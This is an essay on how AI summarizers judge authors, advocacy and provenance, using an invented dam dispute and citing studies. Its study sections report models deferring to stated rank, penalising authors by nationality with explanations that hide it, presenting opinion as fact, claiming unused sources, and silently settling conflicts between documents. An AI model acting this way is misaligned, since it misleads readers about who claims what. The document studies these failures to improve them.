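An exile who left Dorrin twelve years ago may dislike the government just as much, but she runs less risk by saying so. If she used to be a deputy water minister, her account of how the ministry works deserves attention. But she depends on friends for information about last summer's harvest, and she may hope that foreign pressure will let her go home. Describing her as "a former deputy water minister who left Dorrin twelve years ago" gives a reader most of what matters, and takes only a few more words than the less informative "a prominent Dorrin-born analyst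 and commentator".

Ulvania's ambassador knows what her government thinks, and would lose her job for contradicting it in print. She would deny that the dam harmed anyone whether or not it did, so her denial is almost no evidence either way. Her article is still excellent evidence of Ulvania's official position. If she concedes that the reservoir filled faster than the two countries had agreed, that claim is quite credible because it goes against her government's interest.

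The retired general writes that Dorrin can't hold the river without new missile defences, and he sits on the board of a company that makes them. A reader who goes only by nationality would count him as neutral, because he comes from a third country. His explanation of how an army crosses a river under fire is useful, but his claim about what Dorrin should buy needs checking against a source with no financial interest in the purchase. If the summary gives only his rank, readers will give the explanation and the claim the same weight.

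### What models do with expertise and interest

A person's stated rank can greatly change a model's answers. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, followed by a line saying, without reasons, that a person of a certain rank thought the answer was, say, B. On one set of medical questions, a small DeepSeek model scored 54% without an endorsement. Its score rose by 38 percentage points when a board-certified physician endorsed the right answer and fell by 36 when the physician endorsed a wrong one. A first-year student's wrong endorsement lowered the score by only 2 points. The physician's endorsement also made the model more confident in its mistakes.

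Some deference is sensible, since real physicians are usually right about medical exam questions. Deference is harder to defend in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer, yet the models changed their answers most often there. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because Mammen and colleagues read off each model's choice without letting it write out its reasoning.

Models also respond to a stated track record. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a test in which the same source made the same claim, and only its stated record of being right varied. Models followed the claim more often when the record was better. Ashkinaze and colleagues had found that models barely use what they know about a news site's reliability, so putting relevant facts about an author into the prompt may help.

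Interest is harder for models to use. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models with a formula for how a partly selfish adviser decides what to recommend:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

A speaker with λ = 1 cares only about the listener, and one with λ = 0 cares only about himself. A listener who can estimate λ and the speaker's payment can infer from the recommendation how good the product probably is. Four large models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta did roughly this in short invented scenes that stated the payment. Their judgments correlated with the formula's predictions at 0.79 to 0.91.

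The researchers then gave three of these models transcripts of 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube, and every correlation fell below 0.2. A sentence telling the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives helped, but the best result was still only 0.31. The models also did worse on longer transcripts. The dam article is more like a sponsorship segment than an invented scene, because it is long and its author doesn't say what they gain. The models date from 2024, so current ones may do better, but it takes little effort to ask a summarizer who benefits if readers believe the article.

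### The same statement from a Chinese author

Some models react strongly to an author's nationality, the part of a byline that should matter least. *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a Mistral model. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 disputed topics, including vaccine mandates, media freedom and Taiwan's sovereignty, for a total of 4,800 statements. All four models then rated their agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, producing 192,000 assessments. One condition named no author, and the others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the US, or to an AI model.

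Germani and Spitale measured bias as

bias = average agreement with an author named − average agreement with no author named

When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rating model and writing model. This isn't very surprising, because each model had written the position it judged correct, and those positions were mostly moderate. On Taiwan, however, DeepSeek's average agreement with Grok's statements was 56%.

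When the prompt said that "a person from China" had written the same statements, all four models agreed with them less. Agreement fell most for DeepSeek's model, by 6.18 percentage points over all topics and 24.43 points on the group covering Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza. On that group, agreement fell by 14.22 points for Grok 2 and 2.64 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.51 points was not statistically significant.

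In one case, DeepSeek's agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as a person from China. The reason given in its output was that a Chinese person should follow the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. Its agreement with a defence of a free press fell from 95% to 20% with the same change of author. Describing the author as American could also lower agreement. Grok 2's agreement with a case for universal public healthcare fell from 95% for "a person" to 0% for a person from the US, on the grounds that the case didn't fit the American system. On Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors and slightly less with those attributed to American ones.

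Germani and Spitale suggest that the models associate people with their government's views and give lower ratings to statements that depart from them. If so, this adjustment is in the wrong direction. A Chinese citizen who argues for Taiwan's independence is taking a risk, and a statement usually deserves more belief when making it is risky. Even a reasonable suspicion that the byline is fake is no reason to think the argument is worse.

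The experiment asked about agreement with a statement, but a model may have judged whether the statement suited its supposed author instead. The experiment also doesn't show how the models would summarize. A summarizer that made the same mistake might soften a dissident's argument or treat it as an error, but that needs a separate test.

Newer models seem less sensitive to a name, at least on harmless subjects. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon mark the writing quality of four documents, including an exam answer and a report on junior chess in Wales. Changing the name in the filename from Sergey to Chen lowered the average mark by at most 0.05 points out of 10, but the effect on individual documents was sometimes larger. With Chen in the filename instead of Sergey, Gemini marked the exam answer 0.24 points higher and a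 book extract 0.35 points lower. None of the documents concerned a dispute between states, so the result doesn't show that these models would treat a Chinese author fairly on Taiwan.

### The same policy with a different backer

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, varied which government was named as the supporter of two policies, a shared digital customs platform for small exporters and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. Each description ended by saying that the United States, the European Union, China or Russia supported the policy, and four models rated it from 0 to 100. The table gives each model's average rating over both policies, first when it returned only a number and then when it also had to give a short justification.

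| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 / 82.2 | 78.6 / 82.5 | 66.6 / 70.2 | 63.2 / 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 72.0 / 72.0 | 54.5 / 53.9 | 56.9 / 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 / 85.0 | 83.0 / 81.2 | 49.9 / 69.2 | 36.2 / 52.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 / 74.8 | 83.5 / 74.5 | 84.8 / 61.5 | 81.0 / 47.8 |

Some of these gaps may be defensible, because a government has interests that a private citizen does not. A country thinking of joining a system for sharing information about cyberattacks would want to know if Russia backed it. When no justification was given, Claude scored the customs platform only 8 points lower for China than for the United States, and 1 point lower for Russia. For the cyberattack system the gaps were about 27 and 29 points, so the penalty was largest where trust mattered most. It is harder to see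 why Gemini marked down the customs platform by 27.5 points for China and 48.5 for Russia.

Chupilkin accepts that trust in a backer can be relevant, but objects that models factor it in unprompted and that their answers don't show how much it counted. The models often treated American or European support as a sign of credibility, though those governments have interests in customs and cybersecurity too. The experiment had no version without a backer, so it can't separate a penalty for China from a bonus for the United States. It also used just two policies, with ten runs for each combination of model, policy and backer.

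Testing a model in only one way is risky, as DeepSeek's scores show. It scored the four backers almost the same until it had to give an explanation, and then its score for Russia fell by 33 points. Gemini's scores for China and Russia, by contrast, became less harsh when it had to give an explanation.

### Hiding the author from the model

One way to keep a name from distorting a model's judgment is to remove it. The University of Zurich's *AI evaluates texts without bias* (2025), which summarizes Germani and Spitale's study, first advises taking out all information about the author and source. The university also suggests running the same question with and without the source, scoring the text on its evidence, logic, clarity and treatment of counterarguments, and having a person review the result.

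Asking the model to be fair is easier, but doesn't seem to work well. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes research in which models rated economics papers higher when they named top male authors or elite institutions than when they had no names, and warns that fairness instructions are brittle. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) also reports that simple debiasing prompts had limited effect when models judged rival national accounts of historical events. Developers also can't rely on a model's explanation to reveal the influence of a name. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that an author's stated age consistently shifted models' verdicts, but their explanations almost never mentioned it. Comparing a run that names the author with one that doesn't would reveal such a shift.

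The main objection to hiding the source is that it hides conflicts of interest along with nationality. Given the dam article with no name on it, a model may well rate the evidence from three gauges and a failed harvest highly, along with the article's logic. It cannot take into account that Dorrin funds the author's institute, which would be a reason to check the river's other gauges. Hiding the source would also hide the general's seat on the board. Readers of a geopolitical article need this information to decide whom to believe, although it might be fine to withhold it from judges in an essay competition, who want to know who wrote best.

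Hiding the author also removes evidence when the author is a witness. The statement "I counted eleven trucks leaving Keth" is evidence if it comes from a nurse who lives on the road, but not if it comes from someone who has never been there. A summarizer can hide the nurse's name and nationality, but it has to keep where she was and how she knows.

A model may still be able to infer something about an author when the byline is missing. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the best models correctly named a quotation's author only about a quarter of the time. A little-known senior fellow should be even harder to identify, but phrases like "our farmers" will often show which side he is on.

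### Judging the argument before the author

A compromise is to assess the argument first and consider the source afterwards. The model first gets the text without the author's name, nationality or employer. It lists the claims, notes what supports each one, and records which conclusions don't follow. It then receives the author's details, and can revise its assessment of a claim if it can explain how the author's expertise, access or interest bears on that claim. It would have good reason to revise if the author's employer gains from sanctions and he left out seven gauges, but not just because he is from Dorrin.

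The order matters because a name can affect how good the reasoning looks, as Hovland and Weiss found with their Yale students. A name already in the conversation can still influence the model's assessment, so the first step needs a new conversation. The result also has to stay on record. If the model rates the dam article's arithmetic lower after the author's nationality is added, a developer can then see the change and reject it.

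Checking one text at a time has another advantage. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source sometimes described a sensible method and then reported impossible statistics. In one scenario, it claimed that a survey of 2,400 customers put a retention rate between 74.97% and 75.03%, when the real margin would be more than 50 times wider.

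When the models reviewed that claim alone, they identified the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. In the discussion, they usually missed it or went along with it. Across the three scenarios, adding impossible statistics to a sensible method increased the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did. Some models noticed that the range was suspicious and relied on the source anyway. Telling the models to check the numbers tended to reduce their trust in good statistics too.

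This supports a separate first step but doesn't guarantee that it will work. When Pradhan and Goley asked for a statistical review, the models criticized every claim, including the valid ones. A list of objections to the dam article would therefore mean little unless each objection were specific enough to check.

Judging the argument first could also make a model too slow to revise its assessment. A skilled advocate chooses facts that look convincing on their own, so a blind reading will tend to favor the advocate. A model that has called the article well supported may then give the institute's funding too little weight. The second step therefore has to include a search for facts the author may have omitted. This process takes at least two runs, which seems reasonable for a disputed article about a war but excessive for a notice about a trade fair.

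### Experts who don't exist

Everything so far assumes that the author is a real person. In 2020, The Daily Beast's *Right Wing Media Outlets Duped by a Middle East Propaganda Campaign* revealed that Raphael Badani, a columnist for the American site Newsmax, didn't exist. Columns under his name praised Dubai's stability and argued that Iraq should be free of Iranian influence. His biography described him as a geopolitical risk consultant, and his LinkedIn page listed degrees from George Washington and Georgetown universities.

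Badani was one of at least 19 invented people in a network that had placed more than 90 opinion articles in 46 publications, including the *Washington Examiner*, the *Jerusalem Post* and the *South China Morning Post*. The articles praised the United Arab Emirates and called for a harder line on Qatar, Turkey and Iran. *The American Conservative* calls Badani an apparent Emirati fabrication, but *The Daily Beast* didn't establish who ran the network. *The American Conservative* also names "Heshmat Alavi", a fake analyst whom it links to the Iranian exile group MEK, and "Oliver Taylor", an invented activist with a computer-generated face.

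Marc Owen Jones, an academic at a university in Qatar, first noticed the suspicious posts. Qatar was one of the network's main targets, so he may have had an interest in exposing it. That matters little here, because The Daily Beast gathered evidence that doesn't depend on his word. Badani's photographs came from a San Diego businessman's blog and his wife's Facebook page. Someone had mirrored and cropped the network's stolen pictures to defeat image searches. Another invented author, Cindy Xi, claimed a doctorate from the National University of Singapore, which couldn't find her in its records. A third, Amani Shahan, claimed to ghostwrite for The Daily Beast, which employs no ghostwriters.

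A summarizer with a search tool could have made some of these checks before anyone exposed the network. It could have looked for evidence of Badani beyond his own articles and profiles, or searched the Associated Press archive for "Salma Mohamed", who claimed to have worked there. It could have noticed that Shahan's biographies used both male and female pronouns. Many of the authors also wrote for The Arab Eye and Persia Now, two sites registered on the same day, and Persia Now gave a London address that didn't exist. Confirming a degree is harder, because somebody usually has to ask the university.

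A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that an author is fake. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 unfamiliar opinion writers are invented, and that a search finds no independent trace of 90% of the invented ones and 10% of the real ones. It then finds no trace of 9 invented writers and 99 real ones, so a writer with no trace still has a 92% chance of being real. The evidence is much stronger if the employer named in the biography also has no record of the writer. If that happens with 80% of invented writers and 1% of real ones, the chance that the writer is invented rises from 8% to about 88%.

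If a search for an article's author finds nothing, an assistant could write "the article describes its author as a risk consultant, but a search found no independent record of him". It shouldn't call him a fake on that basis alone, since many real people, especially in small or poor countries, leave few traces online. It also shouldn't state as fact that he is a risk consultant.

Several outlets deleted their articles without explanation after the exposure, so a model that had already trained on them, or found a copy elsewhere, would get no warning. The magazine *Human Events* kept its article and explained why. Its editors said that they had found no factual errors, still agreed with the thesis, and were adopting the arguments as the magazine's own. Their reasoning has some merit, since a checked fact is still true if its author turns out to be invented. But checking the facts doesn't reveal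 what the hidden author left out, or on whose behalf. A summary of that article can attribute the argument to *Human Events*, which has accepted responsibility for it, and add that the bylined author never existed.

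## Advocacy presented as neutral analysis

The columns published under the name Raphael Badani, who did not exist, were evidently meant to make readers admire Dubai and worry about Iran. They would have been advocacy even if he had been real. Plenty of people write such articles under their own names and get every fact right.

### What makes a text advocacy

Writing is advocacy when its author aims to move readers toward a conclusion chosen in advance. A falsehood may be only a mistake, as when a tired reporter misreads a gauge and publishes the wrong number.

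An opinion isn't necessarily advocacy. A columnist might come to oppose sanctions only after studying the river's records for a month and changing her mind twice. Advocacy can also contain no stated opinions. Dorrin's embassy could pick accurate crop figures because they make sanctions look reasonable, then publish them on a page that never mentions sanctions.

Bias is an often unconscious slant in how someone sees or reports things. A newspaper whose correspondents all live in Dorrin's capital will probably underreport Ulvania's side, although nobody there intends to. A lobbyist may have no such bias and know exactly how weak his case is. Propaganda usually means advocacy that a state or movement spreads systematically, with little regard for whether it is true. The word is a poor choice for a summary because people tend to apply it only to the other side.

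The definition is awkward for someone who investigates first and campaigns afterwards. Suppose a hydrologist measures the Sarn for ten years, concludes that the dam is ruinous, and then writes an op-ed demanding its removal. The op-ed is advocacy because she had her conclusion before she wrote it, and it may skip the years that don't fit. But she didn't have that conclusion before she took the measurements, so it deserves more belief than the same conclusion from a lobbyist who got it from a client. "Advocacy" describes how someone wrote a text, and a reader still has to work out whether the author is right.

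### Paid pages, placed op-eds and institute reports

"China Watch" is probably the best-known paid supplement. China Daily, an English-language newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, prepares the articles and buys space for them in foreign newspapers. Dai and Luqiu (2020), in *Camouflaged propaganda*, call this practice political native advertising, in which a political actor, such as a foreign government, buys space in an independent outlet for advertisements that look like the outlet's ordinary news stories. The buyer hopes readers will find the advertisement as credible as the newspaper.

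A placed op-ed is one that somebody arranges or drafts for a client, who may stay unnamed. It is harder to recognize than a paid page because the newspaper's opinion editor chose to print it. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, describe a large industry in Washington that produces opinion articles. Think tanks employ staff to edit and place them. In 2015, scholars at the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank where Ekins and Kirby worked, published 944 op-eds, 73 of them in top-ten newspapers. Smaller organizations often hire public relations firms, and former opinion editors earn good money ghostwriting for chief executives, politicians and celebrities. Coppock and colleagues asked around informally and found a going rate of $5,000 to $25,000 per article, depending on the sophistication of the piece and the prestige of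 the newspaper.

Most of those 944 articles presumably made the scholar's own argument and named Cato at the bottom, so readers could see where they came from. Ghostwritten articles are the problem for a summarizer. The byline is accurate in that the person exists and agreed to sign, but readers can't tell from it who had the idea, wrote the sentences or paid.

Reports from an institute funded by an interested government are even harder to classify, because the institute may do real research. A government seldom needs to dictate a finding. Dorrin can fund a study of what the dam did to its farms and decline to fund one on how much water the farms waste. It can choose researchers whose views it already knows, and let the grant lapse if a report embarrasses it. Every measurement in the report may still be sound. When the fellow's op-ed cites the report and the embassy's paid page cites the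 op-ed, readers see what looks like independent research, independent comment and news coverage, although Dorrin paid for all three.

Funding alone doesn't prove that a report is advocacy. An institute with thirty donors can risk displeasing one of them, and an institute that has published results its main donor strongly disliked has shown that it is sometimes willing to do so.

### Marks in the text

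A text may be advocacy if its author cites evidence from only one side, omits the best counter-evidence or presents it weakly, or writes a recommendation as if it were a finding, as in "the evidence shows that sanctions are necessary". A summarizer can catch a recommendation like that without outside knowledge, but needs outside knowledge to notice missing evidence.

Honest writers do all of this too. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, had GPT-5.2 rate 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets. It judged 39% of them slanted to the left or right in framing, tone or language, but presumably few of those were covert advocacy. The 39% figure is rough, because the researchers deliberately included five left-leaning and five right-leaning outlets, and the model's ratings of slant matched human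 ratings 80% of the time.

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 political articles are covert advocacy and that 45 of those are slanted. If 39% of the other 950, or about 370, are also slanted, then only about 11% of slanted articles are covert advocacy. An assistant that treated slant as proof of covert advocacy would be wrong about roughly nine in ten slanted articles. It would also miss careful advocates who keep their language neutral.

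Nobody seems to have made a similar count for missing counter-evidence or for recommendations presented as findings. Both must be common in honest work, since an 800-word article has no room for every objection and policy papers routinely end with recommendations. These marks are therefore a reason to look for what is missing and to word the summary carefully, but poor grounds for accusing anyone of dishonesty. If the text reads "the evidence shows that sanctions are necessary", the assistant can write "the author recommends sanctions", which is accurate regardless of who paid for the article.

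### What readers notice

Readers are bad at spotting paid articles, even labeled ones. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 people a web page with two stories, one of them an advertisement styled as a news article. The advertisement quoted an executive of a company the researchers had invented, and it came in 12 versions, with different labels at the top, middle or bottom of the page. Only 17 people (7%) recognized it as advertising, according to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*.

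Readers were seven times more likely to recognize the advertisement if its label used "advertising" or "sponsored content" than if it used "brand voice" or "presented by". Only 17 readers recognized it, so the ratio could easily have been four or twelve, but the direction is believable. Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* also reports that people recognized such advertisements more often when the disclosure used explicit language in a prominent format.

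In a second experiment, Wojdynski and Evans tracked where people looked. When the label was at the top of the page, 40% looked at it, compared with 60% at the bottom and 90% in the middle. Overall, 17% recognized the article as an advertisement, so most of those who looked at the label did not. These were commercial advertisements, and readers may be warier of an embassy than of a company, although the next experiment gives little reason to think so.

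Dai and Luqiu ran an online survey experiment with real advertisements that the Chinese government had bought in the *Washington Post* and the *Telegraph*. Respondents, including those with more education or media literacy, struggled to tell them from standard news stories. The advertisements were more persuasive when they appeared on an independent outlet's site and readers took them for its news than when they appeared in a government-controlled outlet. This difference is presumably why China buys space in the *Washington Post*. Hovland and Weiss found something similar in 1951 when they put *Pravda*'s name under an article about submarines.

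Dai and Luqiu also found that readers who detected the advertisement trusted the host site less. That gives a newspaper that sells such pages a reason to keep the label discreet. An assistant that names the *Telegraph* as the source of a "China Watch" article without saying who bought the page therefore does some harm to the *Telegraph* as well as to the reader.

### How much op-eds change minds

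Coppock and colleagues tested whether opinion articles persuade anyone. They recruited 3,571 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each either one of five real op-eds or nothing to read. The articles argued for libertarian positions on Amtrak (the American passenger railway), climate change, a flat income tax, veterans' health care and Wall Street. Everyone then answered the same questions about all five subjects.

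All five op-eds persuaded readers. On a seven-point scale of confidence in Wall Street bankers, people who hadn't read an op-ed averaged 2.6, and people who had read the one defending Wall Street averaged 3.5. The climate op-ed had the smallest effect, at 0.43 points. Reading about Wall Street barely changed readers' views of Amtrak, so the op-eds seem to have persuaded people through their arguments rather than by putting them in a libertarian mood. Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction, Democrats by an average of 0.58 points and Republicans by 0.88.

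The researchers repeated the experiment, without the climate article, on 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, academics, lobbyists and financial professionals. The articles persuaded this group too, but less than they persuaded the general public. *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, which recalculates some of the published numbers from the original data, puts the average effect at 0.28 standard deviations for the professionals and 0.52 for the public. About half of the effect had faded after ten days. When the researchers surveyed the public sample again after 30 days, the rest was still there. The Yale press release *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018) gives the cost as about 50 cents to $3 per mind changed, which helps explain why clients pay $25,000 for an article.

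The experiment probably overstates how much an op-ed affects readers in ordinary life. Participants had a reason to read the article properly, and nobody showed them a reply to it. Only about 7% of the professionals the researchers emailed took part. Cato also had an interest in the result, since its scholars wrote four of the five op-eds and it paid the participants. But Cato agreed to let the researchers publish whatever they found, and the researchers had registered most of their analysis in advance.

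Each article appeared with its newspaper's masthead and the author's byline, position and affiliation, and people changed their minds anyway. No version hid the affiliation, so the experiment can't show how much seeing it reduced the articles' influence. The result suggests that an institute's name alone won't protect readers who have never heard of it. Describing an author as "a fellow at an institute that Dorrin's government funds" warns them more clearly than "a fellow at the Sarn Basin Institute".

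### Opinions that come back as facts

An assistant can make advocacy look like fact by leaving out who said it. The main evidence comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 news questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

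They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included citations that didn't support the claim and answers with no sources. Inaccuracy followed at 20% and missing context at 14%. In 6% of answers, the assistant had a significant problem telling opinion from fact.

When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot answered that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". It took this claim from an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra but did not name him. The claim may be right, but a reader in a country that is debating whether to join would want to know that it is a politician's judgment. When Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot explained that the United States was charging the equivalent of what its trading partners charged. That was the White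 House's account, which several economists had refuted.

A word limit could cause the error in the Vondra case. Cutting "Vondra says that" from "Vondra says that NATO provides the best guarantees" turns an attributed claim into a statement about the world. The tariff case is worse because the answer to "how did Trump calculate the tariffs?" was the point in dispute.

Other answers repeated the slant of their sources along with the facts. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. The Belgian evaluator pointed out that those pages don't mention the two constitutional changes that made his long tenure possible. Copilot relied entirely on FIFA to answer where the 2026 World Cup would take place, and called the tournament a "historic event for global football". The German broadcaster DW thought Gemini's description of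 the chip company Nvidia read like a press release, and half of its sources were Nvidia's own. A company's website is a good source for what the company makes, but its promotional language is advocacy, and the assistants copied that too.

An assistant can also give a one-sided answer from a balanced source. When asked about Chinese exports, Copilot used a Czech Radio article about a debate between two people with opposing views, but reported only one side. Similarly, according to *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a model that reads two conflicting documents can settle on one internally and present the result as an ordinary fact. The researchers could detect this choice in the model's internal activity and change which document it answered from, but they only partly succeeded in getting it to disclose the conflict.

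Attributing a claim to the wrong party is nearly as bad as not attributing it at all. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of the Los Angeles fires that came from a researcher at Imperial College London whom ZDF had quoted. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian prime minister at the time. If an assistant did this with the dam article, it would write "the *Meridian* reports that the dam destroyed the harvest", which would lend the newspaper's reputation to the senior fellow's claim.

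The 6% figure is probably too low for summaries of advocacy. It covers all the answers, and many of the questions, such as how many countries would host the World Cup, involved little opinion that could be confused with fact. Answers to questions that called for careful attribution were much worse. Even when the evaluators ignored sourcing, 40% of the answers about whether Orbán was a dictator had a significant issue of some kind.

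The 31% figure for sourcing, by contrast, may be too high for ordinary use. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants averaged about 18%. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the EBU suggests that this may have led Gemini to claim sources it didn't use. Without that instruction, ordinary users might see fewer such false claims.

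The broadcasters aren't neutral judges, because they lose visitors to AI assistants, rated answers about their own coverage, and used the report to ask governments to consider acting. The share of answers that presented opinion as fact ranged from 1% to 17% across broadcasters, perhaps partly because some journalists rated more strictly than others. But the report includes many of the faulty answers alongside what the sources said, and an error like the missing Vondra is real regardless of who noticed it.

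The assistants may also have improved. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with problems telling fact from opinion fell from 12% in December 2024 to 3% six months later. This only suggests progress, because the first round had 362 answers and the second 237, and the questions and some of the product versions were different. All the models are now well over a year old. EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 round seems to have appeared.

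### Summaries that sound more neutral than the article

Xia and colleagues' audit is the closest to a follow-up, although it tested a different task. In February and March 2026, the researchers summarized each of their 13,777 articles using the built-in summary buttons in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article neither supported nor contradicted, often background that the browser had added.

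These are good results, but the measure doesn't account for whether a summary presents advocacy as fact. If the dam article states that the dam destroyed the harvest, a summary that repeats the claim would presumably count as supported, whether or not it attributes the claim to the author.

The summaries also changed the tone. Among articles with a personal tone, which put the author's opinions or a human story ahead of the facts, 73% got a more impersonal summary. Among angry articles, 56% got a calmer one. But only 31% of slanted articles got a less slanted summary. Xia and colleagues don't report how many summaries lost the personal tone and kept the slant, but the gap between 73% and 31% suggests that many did.

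Flattening emotional language improves most news summaries, and many readers will welcome the calmer tone, but in a summary of an opinion article it removes a warning that the piece is advocacy. "Our farmers are burying their crops while the world looks away" is obviously a plea, whereas "The dam has caused severe crop losses, and international measures are under discussion" could come from the United Nations. Xia and colleagues mention the argument that evaluative language helps make a journalist's bias visible. A summarizer that flattens the language should restore the warning with a phrase such as "in an opinion article" or "the author argues".

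The audit covers English-language articles from American outlets and doesn't single out sponsored text. It measured only changes in wording, so whether readers of the calmer summaries are easier or harder to persuade is still an open question.

### Whether models recognize paid or slanted text

Models can often recognize advertising when it is fairly open. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) cites work in which GPT-4o found the sponsored segments of YouTube videos with high accuracy, but YouTubers tend to thank their sponsors by name. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) describes a test in which models had to decide whether social media posts were advertising and did markedly worse on ambiguous ones. Wu and colleagues found that models barely used the sponsor's motive when judging sponsored YouTube segments,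 so a model that recognizes a sponsor may still not allow for its influence.

Simpler software does no better at detecting hidden advertising, because it relies on the disclosure. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026), a study of advertisements that imitate news articles, detects them by matching known disclaimer phrases and typical page layouts. Such software would have very little to match in an embassy's article with the disclaimer cut off.

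No one seems to have published a test of whether assistants drop sponsorship disclosures when they summarize, which is the most important question here. A researcher could easily run one by adding a line such as "Dorrin's embassy paid for this article" to the top, middle or end of a few hundred articles, asking several assistants to summarize each one, and counting how many summaries mention the embassy. Repeating the test with a request for three sentences would show whether the disclosure is among the first details cut.

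Advocates who want to pass for analysts write in an analytical style, and models give that style a lot of weight. In an experiment on a related question, Pradhan and Goley asked six models which of four disagreeing sources they would rely on most. When one source disagreed with the other three and only stated its estimate, the models picked it 7% to 36% of the time. When it also described a suitable method, without giving any results, they picked it 62% to 98% of the time. Technical jargon from the wrong field helped much less with all but one model, so most of the models weren't responding to technical language alone.

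A source that describes its method deserves some credit, since a source with a method is usually better than one without. But an advocate can easily write a paragraph describing a method. The sentence "we analyzed gauge data from the river's lower basin" is only the author's account of his method, and a model can't determine from it which gauges he left out.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) examines spin in medical abstracts, which is wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. The researchers gave models pairs of abstracts, one with spin and one without. The models mistook the difference in wording for a difference in results more than human experts did. Those experts have years of practice at reading abstracts, so an ordinary reader of a geopolitical article might do no better than the models.

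### Whether all analysis is advocacy

Some people will object that every analyst advocates something, since a hydrologist chooses which river to study, an economist decides which costs to count, and a newspaper chooses which war goes on the front page. On this view, an assistant that calls the dam article advocacy and a university's report analysis is only showing which advocacy it prefers.

Every analyst has a point of view, and plenty of respectable analysis comes from people with strong views. But people with equally strong views can differ greatly in what they would publish if the facts went against them. Suppose two institutes both dislike a dam. The first has a 0.9 probability of reporting that the dam ruined the harvest if it did, and 0.8 if it didn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. For the second, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, a ratio of 3. For a reader who starts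 at even odds, the first institute's report raises the probability that the dam ruined the harvest to 0.53, and the second's raises it to 0.75. A summary that fairly describes both institutes as biased still needs to tell the reader about this difference.

An assistant can't know when an author settled on a conclusion, but it can sometimes find outside evidence, such as whether an institute has ever published a result its funder disliked, whether the authors committed to a method before they saw the data, and whether others can redo the calculations. The op-ed study does well on these counts even though Cato had a stake in it. So does part of FDD's memo on state media, which openly advocates but includes its data. Most op-eds offer no such evidence. They may still be right, but confidence in their claims then depends on whatever checking the assistant can do.

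The second half of the objection is a good reason to be careful with the word "advocacy." An assistant that labeled articles one by one would probably apply the word more often to whichever side its training text portrayed unfavorably, and nobody could easily prove the labels wrong. It can usually describe the source instead. "In an opinion article calling for sanctions, a fellow at an institute that Dorrin's government funds argues that the dam ruined the harvest" contains no accusation, and Dorrin's government would find it hard to dispute.

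## Provenance signals and how they are lost

An assistant can describe the Sarn Basin Institute as "an institute that Dorrin's government funds" only if it can find out who funds the institute. To do that, it needs provenance signals, which are marks that show where a text came from, such as bylines, sponsorship labels and legal notices. Publishers, governments and auditors produce plenty of these signals, but many are lost before a model reads the text.

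### What each signal proves

Readers mostly have to take a byline and biography on trust, since an author or editor writes them. A genuine byline shows who takes responsibility for an article, and a frank biography shows whom that person works for. But people can invent an author, as someone did with Raphael Badani, or the author's employer. *OpenAI выявила российскую ботоферму, использовавшую ChatGPT*, a Russian-language news report, describes ChatGPT accounts with apparent links to Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute. The institute's website presented it as an Israeli think tank that worked with scholars such as Noam Chomsky.

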